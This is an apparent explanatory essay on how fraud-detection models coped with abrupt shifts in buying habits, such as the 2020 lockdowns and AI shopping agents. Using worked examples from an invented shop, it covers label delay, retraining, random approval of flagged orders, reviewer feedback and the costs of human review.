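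Ferreira writes that transactions fell, the alert rate stayed flat and the number of alerts stayed very stable, which can't all be true if the rate means alerts divided by transactions. Suppose the invented shop lost 30% of its orders but still received 200 frauds a day, as Ferreira says that fraud remained at the same level, and still caught 140 of them. If it also raised 1,088 alerts a day as before, 948 of them would still be for genuine orders, but out of 69,800 genuine orders instead of 99,800. The false positive rate would rise from 0.95% to 1.36%. A steady number of alerts during a slump can therefore mean that genuine orders are more likely to be flagged.

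The claim about fraud detection was provisional as well, because cardholders still had time to dispute payments from the first weeks of the crisis.

Ferreira concedes that a drastic rise in transactions could affect the models, although he expects the effect to be brief. He adds that a sudden reopening would have been harder than the gradual one that governments chose. His claim that the models coped is therefore largely limited to a fall in activity followed by a slow recovery.

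Feedzai's cofounder Pedro Bizarro had given a somewhat different account on 30 April. In *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*, Kahn (2020) describes Feedzai as retraining its models on new data when habits change. Bizarro told him that a large national bank produces tens of millions of transactions in five days, enough to train a good model easily, although few of those transactions would have reliable fraud labels yet. Ferreira, however, writes that Feedzai had not had to adjust its models. Perhaps some clients' models needed retraining and others didn't, but it's hard to see how both statements could describe the same models.

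Bizarro also noticed that, with expensive airline tickets unavailable, thieves were using stolen cards for groceries and other everyday goods because such purchases stand out less. He calls this "sugar and rice" fraud. According to Ferreira, the models had learned to treat large grocery purchases as normal. This kind of fraud would therefore be among the harder kinds for such a model to catch, and the cases it missed would not change the alert rate.

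### Reports of false positives elsewhere

Other reports from 2020 describe struggling fraud systems. Kahn writes that when what is normal changes for everyone, these systems can produce too many false positives, which block legitimate purchases and overwhelm the analysts who investigate alerts. Michal Pechoucek, then chief technology officer of the security company Avast, told Kahn that firms with this problem switch their systems off or raise the threshold for an alert, and that more fraud may then go undetected. FICO presented raising the threshold as the solution. Pechoucek added that skilled attackers may set off false alarms on purpose so that analysts learn to ignore alerts.

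Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’*, an opinion piece by industry analysts, describes "dramatically more false positives" but doesn't quantify the rise. It also says that reviewers were less able to handle the extra alerts, because many financial firms had fewer staff at work and were carrying out fewer investigations, more slowly. In the invented shop, the change in honest customers' habits raises the number of flagged orders from 1,088 to 3,334 a day. A team that could just keep up before would now review about a third of them, even at full staffing.

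WatersTechnology's *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* has the same publisher as the Chartis piece, Infopro Digital, and the two share most of a sentence about detection systems "struggling to cope", so they are better counted as one report than as two independent ones.

Mastercard agreed with Feedzai. Its president of cyber and intelligence solutions, Ajay Bhalla, told Kahn that people had moved online but had not greatly changed what they bought, which brands they chose or how much they spent. He said a system that also checks addresses, IP addresses and devices could therefore handle the shift easily. He acknowledged exceptions, such as a manager working from home who uses a personal laptop and a company card to send something to a colleague's house.

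The firms may disagree partly because they had different customers. Chartis cites a 74% rise in transaction volumes across most retail sectors in March 2020, while Ferreira reports a steep fall, probably because the first figure covers online shopping and the second covers card payments generally. A firm that screened payments for online shops would have seen far more unfamiliar behaviour than one whose clients' cardholders had mostly stopped spending. The sources' interests also differed, since Feedzai and Mastercard had systems to defend, while Pechoucek had invested in a startup that sells extra protection for automated systems. Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a digest of a May 2020 MIT Technology Review article, fairly sums up what is known when it says that how bad things were depended on whom one asked. One consultancy saw automation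 "in tailspin", while other firms said that their systems were just about holding up, with a manual correction when needed.

### What UK banks told their regulator

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports on a voluntary survey that the Bank of England conducted in August 2020. The Bank had no model to sell, and it asked many banks the same questions. It received answers from 17 UK banks, nine foreign banks with operations in the UK and six insurers. The paper leaves out the insurers because there were too few to represent their industry. The 26 banks held around 88% of all UK bank assets.

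Around 35% of the banks (roughly nine of the 26) reported that Covid had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Half said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About a third said Covid had a positive effect on their planned investment in applications against financial crime.

The 35% covers all of a bank's models. The questionnaire listed model performance as one of many possible issues and didn't ask about fraud models separately. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was economic changes such as rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, which would probably affect credit models more than fraud models. Banks could rate an effect as small or large but gave no measurements.

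Some of the other 65% may also have had trouble, because a bank can report a decline only if it has noticed one. Dave mentions 2021 surveys by FICO and the consultancy McKinsey in which most organisations were not regularly monitoring their AI programs after launch. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) drew the related lesson that firms need to monitor and validate their models more continuously instead of relying on static tests.

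### Nobody published a comparison with and without reviewers

None of these accounts compares a fraud system's errors with and without human review. No such comparison from the pandemic appears to have been published, though a bank may well have made one for its own use. The accounts offer only opinions about the value of review. Martin Rehak, cofounder of the startup Resistant AI, told Kahn that human review is essential, especially when a false alarm has serious consequences, as when a bank blocks an important payment by a valued customer. He may be right, but his company stands to benefit from that view because it designs its software to work alongside human fraud analysts.

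A bank could have compared its analysts with its model fairly simply, by sending a random half of its flagged payments to analysts and letting the model's decision stand for the other half. It would also have had to approve a small random sample of the payments that the analysts or the model would otherwise have refused, to learn how many were genuine. After a few months, it could have counted the errors in each half. But few fraud departments would have volunteered to do this in April 2020, when they were short-staffed and alerts were piling up.

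The nearest case outside fraud is Stitch Fix, a clothing retailer whose software recommends items to thousands of human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. When people began working from home, sales of leggings and similar clothes rose by 350% in a quarter and the recommendations went out of date. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the stylists had to anticipate more of what customers would want themselves, and the company's director of data science credited them with keeping customers. She gave no figures for how well they chose with or without the software. Stylists already made the final choice on every order before the pandemic, so Stitch Fix didn't test what happens when a firm sends only the uncertain cases to people. She also stressed the stylists' personal connection with clients, which a fraud analyst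 reviewing a stranger's order doesn't have.

### Purchases by AI shopping agents

Buying habits may now be changing again as customers begin to use AI shopping agents, which are programs that choose and pay for products on their behalf. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* explains why existing models could misclassify these purchases. A rapid series of transactions used to be a warning sign, because no human can place hundreds of orders in a few seconds, but an authorised agent can do so legitimately. Some systems also check how a person types or handles a device, and a purchase through an agent provides no such data. Firms trained today's models on data that include no agent customers, and nobody yet knows what normal behaviour for an agent looks like.

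These are arguments about how the features work, and FICO sells a product that it says can help. It does not report how many agent purchases its clients' models wrongly flag. Its numbers are forecasts, not evidence that fraud models are failing now. They are for $1.7 trillion of purchases through agents by 2030 and more than $58.3 billion of fraud losses tied to generative AI in the same year.

Actual measurements are scarce. Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* includes one from the British retailer John Lewis, which said in September 2026 that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Many searches don't end in a purchase, however, and surveys suggest that customers hesitate at the point of payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that half of Americans say they have bought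 something with the help of AI, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay. Kumari's *As AI agents enter festive shopping, banks warn of fraud* describes a survey of 28,000 people in 17 countries. Half would prefer to tell an AI what they want and buy in one place, and 58% said they double-check its recommendations. These survey answers may differ from what people actually do.

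So far the change looks slower than the one in March 2020, when habits shifted within weeks. A gradual change gives firms time to update their models, provided they can tell which orders come from agents. Still, if agents placed only 2.5% of the invented shop's genuine orders and the model flagged half of those, the shop would have about 1,200 false positives a day on top of its usual 948.

At present, shops often can't tell whether a program placed an order. Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles in September 2026 that call for AI agents to identify themselves when they take part in a transaction. *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes how Amazon blocked Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, partly because it didn't identify itself clearly enough on Amazon's website. Even if an agent identified itself, the shop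 still wouldn't know whether the cardholder had authorised the order, and the six banks warn that criminals could use their own agents or impersonate honest ones.

Agents may also make the fraud labels less accurate. The banks expect more disputes, since an agent can buy the wrong thing or spend too much. If a cardholder reports such a purchase as fraud, the shop's records will contain an authorised order marked as fraudulent, and the next model will learn from it.

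Like the model, human reviewers would have few past examples to go by. FICO points out that investigators have spent 30 years tracing transactions back to one person, whereas a customer's agent may pass the task to a second agent, which may pass it to a third. An analyst reviewing such a case would have to work out who authorised what.

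## What transaction records show about retraining

American Express took nearly a year to release its rebuilt fraud model in 2020, partly because it was short of computing capacity. The other main cause of delay was that a model can learn about new buying habits only from orders known to be fraudulent or genuine, and firms usually find this out weeks or months after the purchase.

### A hundred days from the shift to a new model

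Suppose the invented shop's honest customers change their habits on day 1, while thieves carry on as before. Every chargeback arrives 45 days after the order, and the staff want four weeks of labelled orders from the new period before they retrain. (Real delays vary more. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait for reliable fraud labels at 30 to 180 days.)

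| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Honest customers change their habits |
| 3 | Staff notice that the number of flagged orders has tripled |
| 46 | Chargebacks arrive for orders placed on day 1 |
| 73 | Chargebacks arrive for orders placed on day 28, completing the four weeks |
| 80 | Staff finish retraining and tuning the model |
| 94 | The new model finishes a two-week trial, scoring live orders without affecting them |
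| 101 | After a week on a small share of orders, the new model takes over |

During those hundred days the shop refuses 3,194 genuine orders a day instead of 948, which adds up to about 225,000 extra false declines. Most of the delay comes from waiting for labels. Genuine orders take as long to label as fraudulent ones, because the usual sign of a genuine order is that nobody has disputed it.

During the trial, staff can spot a crash or far too many alerts, but they can't yet measure the new model's error rate on the orders it scores, because chargebacks on those orders take weeks to arrive. They have to measure accuracy on labelled orders that they kept out of training, and by day 94 even the newest of those are more than nine weeks old.

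Waiting also yields fewer confirmed frauds than one might expect. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, four weeks of trade contain 5,600 frauds among 2.8 million orders. The shop refuses 3,920, so chargebacks can confirm only the other 1,680, spread across all products and fraud methods. A shop with a hundredth of the orders would have about 17, or about four if it retrained on a single week to save time.

### Noticing the change is the quick part

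A firm can detect many shifts without any labels by comparing recent orders with older ones. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts orders into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

When unusual orders rise from 10% to 60% of the shop's genuine trade, and familiar ones fall from 90% to 40%, the index is about 1.3. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a warning, so the shop would be warned once it had a day or two of orders to compare.

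This kind of alarm misses any drift that leaves the mix of orders unchanged. Solozobov artificially altered some of the data on 1.37 million loans made by Lending Club. When he altered the borrowers' features, the PSI for features rose by up to 1.84. When he altered only which loans went bad, his four monitors did not change at all. They could not have detected this change because none of them uses the outcomes, so a firm may have this kind of drift even when its dashboard shows nothing unusual.

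A lockdown changes the mix of orders, so a firm would notice the change, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether honest customers or thieves were responsible. Tests of statistical significance don't help much, because with millions of records almost any difference is significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a shift was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

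Some banks adapt their models without relying on automatic alarms. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues write that adaptation is mostly manual and begins when a specialist discovers a new type of fraud, at their own bank or a competitor, or reviews the model's overall performance. A change in honest customers' behaviour produces no new type of fraud, so only the performance review would reveal it.

Small, local changes take longer to find. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tests a method that chooses which few cases to label. For one artificial test function that changed abruptly for 1% of possible inputs, the paper reports detection after about 18 time steps on average when the change was three times the size of the random noise, and about 120 when it was the same size as the noise. A new fraud tactic aimed at one product would be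 closer to this kind of problem than a lockdown is.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, distinguish active adaptation, in which an alarm triggers retraining, from passive adaptation, in which the firm updates its model on a schedule. They consider active adaptation better suited to abrupt changes. But in the invented shop, detection takes only the first three of 101 days, so even a perfect alarm would bring the new model forward by at most three days. Tax and colleagues see an unused opportunity in the chargeback deadline, which limits how late a label can arrive. In 2021, they knew of no research on detecting drift when the delay has a known maximum.

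### Refused orders leave no evidence

The electronics shop refuses every order above $200 that comes from a new device and goes to a new address. Since the shift, honest customers have placed 1,080 of these orders a day and thieves have placed 20. By day 73 the shop has labels for 2.7 million orders from the new period, but none for orders of this type. This is the problem of selective labels. How the retrained model treats such orders depends on how the staff record the refusals.

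If staff leave refused orders out of the training data, the model gets no new evidence about this type and has to rely on any surviving records from when the shop approved such orders. About 10% of those were fraudulent. If staff record the refusals as fraud, the fraud rate appears to be 100%, and the new model will refuse these orders with more confidence than the old one did. If they record the refusals as genuine because nobody disputed them, the rate appears to be zero, and the new model will approve every order of this type, including those from the 20 thieves a day. Approving them all happens to be the right decision at present, but the same labelling would also lead the model to approve a type that was 90% fraudulent.

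Nanduri, Jia and colleagues (2020) warn in *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* that a merchant who refuses almost all fraud will have almost no confirmed frauds to train its next model on. That model will probably be inaccurate, and the problem can get worse with each round of retraining.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Another year of trading under the same rule would add about 35 million labelled orders, but none of the type the shop refuses.

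### Approving a few flagged orders at random

One remedy is to approve a small random share of the orders that the model would refuse, and wait to see which produce chargebacks. Suppose the electronics shop approves 5% of the 1,100 orders, or 55 a day. If honest customers are responsible for the rise, the model is wrong about most of these orders, and the sample will contain about 54 genuine orders and one fraud. At $10 of profit on a genuine order and $105 of loss on a fraud, the shop earns $435 a day. If thieves placed the extra 900 orders, the model is right about most of them. The sample will then contain about 46 frauds and nine genuine orders, and the shop loses $4,740 a day.

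The size of the sample depends on what the shop wants to know. One day's sample of 55 orders is enough to tell one fraud from 46. The electronics shop should start refusing orders at a fraud rate of 8.7%, and it would want about a week's sample to tell that rate from 1.8%. Among the week's 385 orders, it would expect seven frauds at the lower rate and 33 at the higher one.

The labels still take time to arrive, but the shop needn't wait for all of them if the difference is large. Suppose a tenth of chargebacks arrive within ten days. One day's sample should then produce four or five disputes by day 11 if thieves caused the rise, and almost certainly none if honest customers did.

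Staff also have to weight the approved orders in training. If the shop approves one flagged order in 20, each approved order should count as 20, because it also represents the 19 that the shop refused. An order with probability q of approval gets the weight 1/q. Without the weights, the training data would contain too few orders of the flagged kinds. But the weights also magnify the effect of chance. One day's sample would contain one fraud on average, but it could easily contain none or three, which would put the estimated fraud rate at 0% or 5.5%.

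Card issuers also notice which merchants send them fraud and may refuse more of their orders, a cost the shop wouldn't see in its own accounts at first. Nanduri and colleagues found that when Microsoft's chargeback rate rose by one percentage point, the share of its payments that banks accepted, measured by value, fell by about 15 points. They read this as cause and effect, though their evidence is a correlation over time. If the same ratio held for the invented shop, an extra 46 frauds a day among nearly 100,000 orders would eventually lead banks to refuse about 700 more orders a day. Thieves could also exploit the lottery by resubmitting orders, since an order submitted 20 times would on average get through once. The shop can reduce this risk by drawing lots for each delivery address instead of each order.

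Some shops get this information without an experiment. The clothing shop earns more on each genuine order, so it approves these orders anyway and receives all 1,100 labels a day.

Other fields have a similar problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines how to choose claims for investigation when fraud is discovered only by investigating. Always picking the claims with the highest predicted risk can therefore prevent the model from ever correcting its mistakes. The paper proposes picking high-risk claims most often but giving every claim some chance of being picked.

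Customs officers face the same choice, because they can inspect only some shipments while new goods and new kinds of fraud keep appearing. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes ADAPT, a system that adjusts the share of inspections used for exploration, meaning those done to learn something new. It bases this share on the model's recent performance and how much the data have drifted. In tests on several years of data from four countries, each country needed a different amount of exploration. So there is no reason to think that 5% would suit every shop, or even the same shop before and after a lockdown.

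### Reviewers' verdicts as early labels

A fraud analyst can label an order long before a chargeback could. Mao and colleagues report that manual review decisions come back within minutes or a few hours, though not every online business can afford reviewers. In the invented timeline, labelling a sample of flagged orders by hand could remove the 45-day wait and let the new model take over on day 56 instead of day 101. If the reviewers' labels are correct, that would spare about 100,000 honest orders.

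Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analysed more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders to test how best to use such verdicts. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The data came from Worldline, a payments company where one of the researchers worked. In their set-up, investigators check the 100 cards with the riskiest payments each day and phone the cardholders. The model gets labels for those cards' recent transactions at once, and for all other transactions a week later.

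These two sets of labels differ in more than age. The investigators' labels are few and come only from cards that the model already considered risky, while the delayed labels cover all payments but are out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on each set and averaged the two fraud probabilities:

P(fraud | **x**) = α P_feedback(fraud | **x**) + (1 − α) P_delayed(fraud | **x**), with α = 0.5.

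Combining separate models trained on the investigators' labels and the delayed labels found more frauds among the top alerts than a single model trained on all the labels. The delayed labels greatly outnumber the investigators' more recent ones, so the recent labels have little influence when the two are pooled. Even the model trained only on investigators' labels found more frauds among its top alerts than the pooled model or the delayed model. But it was the worst at ranking all payments by risk, because its training data contained so few ordinary purchases. That makes such a model risky for a shop that refuses orders automatically, since most of the orders it could wrongly refuse are ordinary purchases.

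To imitate an abrupt shift, the team made ten short streams of payments, each joining two non-consecutive months so that there was a sudden change in the middle. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the model that used only delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combination that also used the verdicts. These falls are relative, so a share of 40% would drop to 35% with delayed labels alone and to about 37% with the combination. Using the verdicts made the fall over a third smaller.

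That experiment is probably the closest of these to spring 2020, but it differs in several ways. The joined months came from ordinary trading, well before the pandemic. The delay was only one week, much shorter than most chargebacks take, which probably understates the value of early labels. But the simulated investigators' labels came from the final records, so they were free of the mistakes real investigators make. If real investigators wrongly flag payments with new delivery addresses, as the model does, training on their verdicts will reinforce the error. The experiment counted frauds found in a fixed number of checks on payments that had already gone through, so there were no false declines to count.

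The models did better with 30 days of investigators' labels and a 15-day delay than with 15 days of labels and a one-week delay, so the extra labels outweighed the longer wait. Results also improved when the simulated investigators could check more than 100 cards a day.

The team also tried to correct for the fact that investigators see only risky cards. They gave each transaction in the investigators' set the weight

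w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | **x**, y),

where s = 1 means that the transaction is in that set. This is the same idea as weighting randomly approved orders, but here it made the results worse. The transactions most likely to be in the set were also the most likely frauds, so the weights reduced the influence of exactly the cases that the model needed to recognise. As a check, the team replaced the investigators' set with a random selection of payments above €500, and there the weighting worked. Random approval avoids the trouble because the shop chooses the probability itself and can make it the same for likely frauds and likely honest orders.

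Reviewers could also check some low-risk orders just to gather information. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses a similar pair of models but treats the choice of which payments to check as part of the learning problem. After an abrupt shift, there is more reason than usual to check some orders for information, because the shop no longer knows which flagged orders are risky.

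*Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (Kadam, 2024), by an employee of the fraud-prevention company Vesta, reports larger gains from a small number of expert labels. Experts labelled 3,457 of 1.25 million transactions, and Kadam then spread their verdicts to other transactions that shared an email address, phone number or payment details. The expert labels alone raised the average area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction) by 7.2%. Models that use the links between transactions gained about 9%, and ordinary models about 3.5%.

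Two details make these results hard to trust. First, several of the ordinary models score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Logistic regression scores 0.33 without feedback, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.67, better than any other ordinary model. Second, the experts labelled 150 fraudulent and 150 genuine transactions in each of ten test periods. A firm waiting for chargebacks can't draw 150 frauds at random, because it doesn't yet know which transactions are fraudulent. At the average fraud rate, each period would have contained about 270 frauds, so the experts would have labelled more than half of them.

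### How much history to use

Once the labels have arrived, staff have to decide how far back the training data should go. Take the orders above $200 again, and suppose that the shop somehow knows the true status of all of them. After four weeks of the new habits, three possible windows would give these results:

| Training window | Orders of this type | Fraudulent | Estimated fraud rate | Frauds of all types |
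| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last 365 days | 98,200 | 7,300 | 7.4% | 73,000 |
| Last 56 days | 36,400 | 1,120 | 3.1% | 11,200 |
| Last 28 days | 30,800 | 560 | 1.8% | 5,600 |

The true rate is now 1.8%. The estimate from the year-long window is four times too high because most of that window predates the shift. The estimate from the four-week window is correct, but that window contains only a thirteenth as many frauds and no examples of methods that thieves use only at Christmas.

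Microsoft had the same difficulty with new kinds of fraud. A single model trained on 12 months of data couldn't learn the patterns of the last few weeks, because older patterns outnumbered them. A model trained only on recent data soon lost the patterns in older records. Nanduri and colleagues describe how the company combined the two. Every week it trains a long-term model on at least a year of transactions with confirmed outcomes. It then uses that model's score as a feature in a short-term model trained on the latest data, including transactions whose outcomes are still unconfirmed. The short-term model can rely on the long-term score where it still works and adjust it where recent transactions show a different pattern.

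A recent order without a chargeback may still be fraudulent, because chargebacks take time to arrive. Microsoft's system estimates final fraud rates from the chargebacks received so far and the pace at which they arrived in earlier months. For example, if a fifth of chargebacks normally arrive within two weeks, and a two-week-old batch of orders has produced 12 chargebacks, the final number should be about 60. This recovers some of the time lost to label delay, but it assumes that cardholders dispute charges as quickly as they used to, which is doubtful when their other behaviour has changed.

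Microsoft reports that fraud losses fell by 0.52% from 2016 to 2018, which it values at $75 million. The 0.52% is presumably a share of sales, because if it were a share of losses, fraud would have exceeded $14 billion. Wrongful refusals fell by 1.38 percentage points by value and 0.36 points by number of purchases. Manual reviews fell from 0.55 million to 0.24 million, a drop of 56%, although Microsoft also reports 70%, perhaps to allow for growth in sales. These are the company's own before-and-after figures for part of its business. They can't show how much the two-model design contributed, because Microsoft changed its features, models and decision rules together. The period also contains no shock like that of 2020, though Microsoft says the system coped with new shopping behaviour at product launches.

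*Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues, 2024) directly compared ways of updating models. The team used 50 million online payments from Worldline over 153 days, apparently in 2018, with a fraud rate of 0.201%. Each model was a neural network first trained on 61 days of data, which would include about 40,000 frauds at that rate. Labels became available after seven days. For each of 70 test days, the team measured the precision of the 100 riskiest alerts.

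| Method | Average precision | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never updated | 20.5% | none |
| Retrained from scratch daily on a sliding window | 22.6% | 182 minutes |
| One network, updated daily with new payments | 23.0% | 19 minutes |
| Ten networks, updated daily | 24.3% | 106 minutes |
| Ten networks, only the last layer updated | 25.4% | 89 minutes |
| Ten networks, trained to differ from one another | 26.2% | 126 minutes |

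Daily retraining found only about two more frauds per hundred alerts than never updating. The best group of ten models found nearly four more than the retrained network. The benefit of updating looks larger across the whole ranking of payments, where daily retraining raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.070 to 0.101. In ordinary times, a model a few months old is worse but still usable, and its design matters as much as how recently it was trained. These results don't show how an outdated model would perform after an abrupt shift, when failing to update should do much more harm.

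Updating with each new day's payments was slightly more accurate than retraining from scratch and took about a tenth of the time. But Lebichot and colleagues found that some days' data caused lasting errors in the simple updated network. Networks in which only the last layer could change recovered faster, because their other layers still reflected the original 61 days.

### When habits partly return

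A model that has adapted to lockdown may make the opposite errors when lockdown ends. Continual updating makes this worse if the model loses its old knowledge, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Lebichot and colleagues measured forgetting by testing each updated network on payments from earlier days and comparing its precision with what it had been just after those days' labels arrived. Networks with no protection against forgetting did poorly. Mixing old payments into each update reduced forgetting, but data protection law limits how long a firm may store them. The team therefore also tried artificial payments that imitated the old ones, with similar success. The ten networks trained to differ, which were the most accurate method, forgot more than the ten with only the last layer updated. The team and its industrial partner preferred updating only the last layer, as a compromise.

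In the invented shop, the new model takes over on day 101 but reflects orders from days 1 to 28. Suppose restrictions ease on day 90 and honest customers return halfway to their old habits. Each day they now place 630 orders above $200 and thieves still place 20, so the fraud rate among these orders is 3.1%. The new model's estimate is 1.8% and the old model's is 10%. The new model's estimate is too low, but it still rightly leads the electronics shop to approve these orders. If the shop went back to the old model, it would refuse all 650 and lose a net $4,200 a day.

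If customers return fully to their old habits, the true rate is 10% again and the old model is right. Keeping the new one then costs the shop $300 a day on this type of order. So if the shop is unsure how far habits have returned, it risks less by keeping the new model. For a type of order that used to be mostly fraudulent, going back to the old model could be less risky.

Firms sometimes store old models to reuse later. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, point out that this assumes the old conditions have returned, just as retraining assumes that the latest data are sound. They argue that a firm should find out why a model has deteriorated before choosing a remedy. In their example, a faulty sensor has corrupted 80% of the labels in a batch of data, so retraining is worse than doing nothing. A fraud team that records thousands of refused honest orders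 as fraud has a similar problem, because its new labels are also wrong.

The shop can partly avoid the wait for labels, because it can count orders of each type on the day they arrive. If it assumes that thieves still place 20 orders above $200 a day, it can divide 20 by the total of 650 and immediately estimate a fraud rate of 3.1%. The assumption could be badly wrong, but the shop could check it with a small random sample of approved orders.

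### When retraining is enough

Retraining works well when a change lasts much longer than the time it takes to respond. If the new habits last two years, the hypothetical shop uses an outdated model for about a seventh of that time. If they last three months, the new model is ready only after they have ended. Retraining can also handle a gradual change, as the earlier example of a fifty-week shift showed.

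The firm also needs to know what happened to a fair sample of the orders it used to refuse. Without random approvals or reliable verdicts from reviewers, it may keep refusing the same honest customers even if it retrains every night. A large bank or payment processor has an advantage over a small shop because it collects enough confirmed frauds in a few weeks to fit a model to the new period.

Retraining works better if fraud itself has stayed the same. Tax and colleagues note that models trained on labelled fraud do best against attacks that were already under way when the firm trained them. A retrained model should therefore cope well with thieves who haven't changed their methods. Even then, it can't tell fraud from genuine transactions where its features no longer distinguish the two.

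Few firms will meet these conditions in the first weeks of an abrupt change. The invented shop knows on day 3 that something is wrong but can't expect a better model before day 56. Until then, it can move its threshold, write exceptions for particular kinds of order, or have people review orders individually.

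## When sending uncertain cases to people should help

Simple arithmetic describes how individual review affects accuracy. If the shop sends a share ρ of its orders to analysts and leaves the rest to the model, then

overall accuracy = (1 − ρ) × (model's accuracy on the orders it decides) + ρ × (analysts' accuracy on the orders they decide)

Subtracting the accuracy of the model working alone gives

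gain in accuracy = ρ × (analysts' accuracy − model's accuracy), both measured on the reviewed orders

So review raises accuracy only if people are more accurate than the model on the orders they receive. An analyst who is better than the model on most orders can still lower accuracy if the shop sends her the ones she finds hardest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses the same sum, with losses in place of accuracies, as the quantity that a combined system should minimise.

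A model that hands its least certain cases to people usually makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common way to show this, which is to plot the error rate on the kept cases against the share of cases rejected. The plot leaves out the mistakes of whoever decides the rejected cases, so the error rate it shows can fall while the firm as a whole does worse.

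Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that if people do better than the best fully automatic model on any group of cases, even a small one, some division of the work between people and a model beats full automation. The firm still has to find that group.

### Reviewing every flagged order

After honest customers change their habits, the invented shop's model flags 3,334 orders a day, of which 140 are fraudulent and 3,194 are genuine. If the shop refuses them all, it is right about only 4.2% of them. Suppose that analysts review every one instead, and that they clear 90% of the genuine orders and stop 80% of the frauds. (These rates are invented. Experiments with real reviewers come later.) The analysts are then right about 2,987 of the 3,334, or 89.6%, and the identity gives

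96.67% × 99.94% + 3.33% × 89.6% = 99.6%

Without analysts, the model's accuracy is 96.7%. With them, false declines fall from 3,194 to 319 a day, but missed frauds rise from 60 to 88 because the analysts approve 28 fraudulent orders that the model would have declined. When a shop declines flagged orders by default, review is bound to add some missed frauds, because reviewers can approve a flagged fraud but can't catch one the model didn't flag.

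The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of the analysts' skill. If the shop tossed a coin for each flagged order, its accuracy would still rise, to 98.3%. Nearly all the flagged orders are genuine, so any method that releases many of them raises accuracy.

Approving every order without review is a tougher comparison. It misses all 200 frauds but is 99.8% accurate, and the analysts are less accurate than that. To do better, they would have to stop more fraudulent orders than they refuse genuine ones. They stop 112 frauds a day, so they could wrongly refuse at most 3.5% of the genuine orders in the queue, but they refuse 10%. The same analysts passed this test before the shift with the same error rate, because the queue then held only 948 genuine orders and the limit was 11.8%.

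Of course, a shop that approves everything will soon attract more thieves. The comparison also needs costs, which accuracy ignores.

### When a review is worth its price

A reject option is a rule that lets a classifier withhold a decision. The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, worked out when such a machine should decline to name a smudged letter. One version of his solution minimises the expected loss, given a loss for each outcome, and the other minimises the error rate for a given rate of rejection.

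In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule for two classes is to reject a case when the probability of either class lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection and every error costs 1. If c is 0.2, the machine rejects any case with a probability of fraud between 20% and 80%.

In fraud detection the two errors have different costs, so the band isn't symmetrical. Suppose a missed fraud costs the shop $100, a false decline costs $20, and a review costs $3 and always gives the right answer. For an order with probability p of being fraudulent, the expected costs are

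| Action | Expected cost | At p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 100p | $1 | $10 | $90 |
| Refuse | 20(1 − p) | $19.80 | $18 | $2 |
| Review | 3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

Review is cheaper than approval if p is above 3%, and cheaper than refusal if p is below 85%. The shop should review the order if p is between those limits.

Without analysts, the shop would switch from approving to refusing at a probability of 16.7%, where both cost $16.67. A review saves the most money at that point, so a review that cost more than $16.67 would never be worthwhile.

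This changes which orders count as uncertain. An order with a 10% probability of fraud is 90% likely to be genuine, so it would count as fairly safe by many measures of confidence. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) uses p(1 − p) as its simplest measure of a model's uncertainty, which is highest at 50%. For this shop, an order at 50% is less urgent to review than one at 16.7%, because refusing it costs only $10 on average.

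Real analysts make mistakes, and these belong in the cost of a review. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by charging the expert's own errors plus a fee. Analysts who stop 80% of frauds and clear 90% of genuine orders add 0.2 × $100 for each fraud and 0.1 × $20 for each genuine order, so a review costs

3 + 20p + 2(1 − p) = 5 + 18p

When analysts' mistakes are included, review costs less than approval if the probability of fraud is above about 6%, and less than refusal if it is below about 39%. The mistakes narrow the range in which review is the cheapest option from 82 percentage points to about 33.

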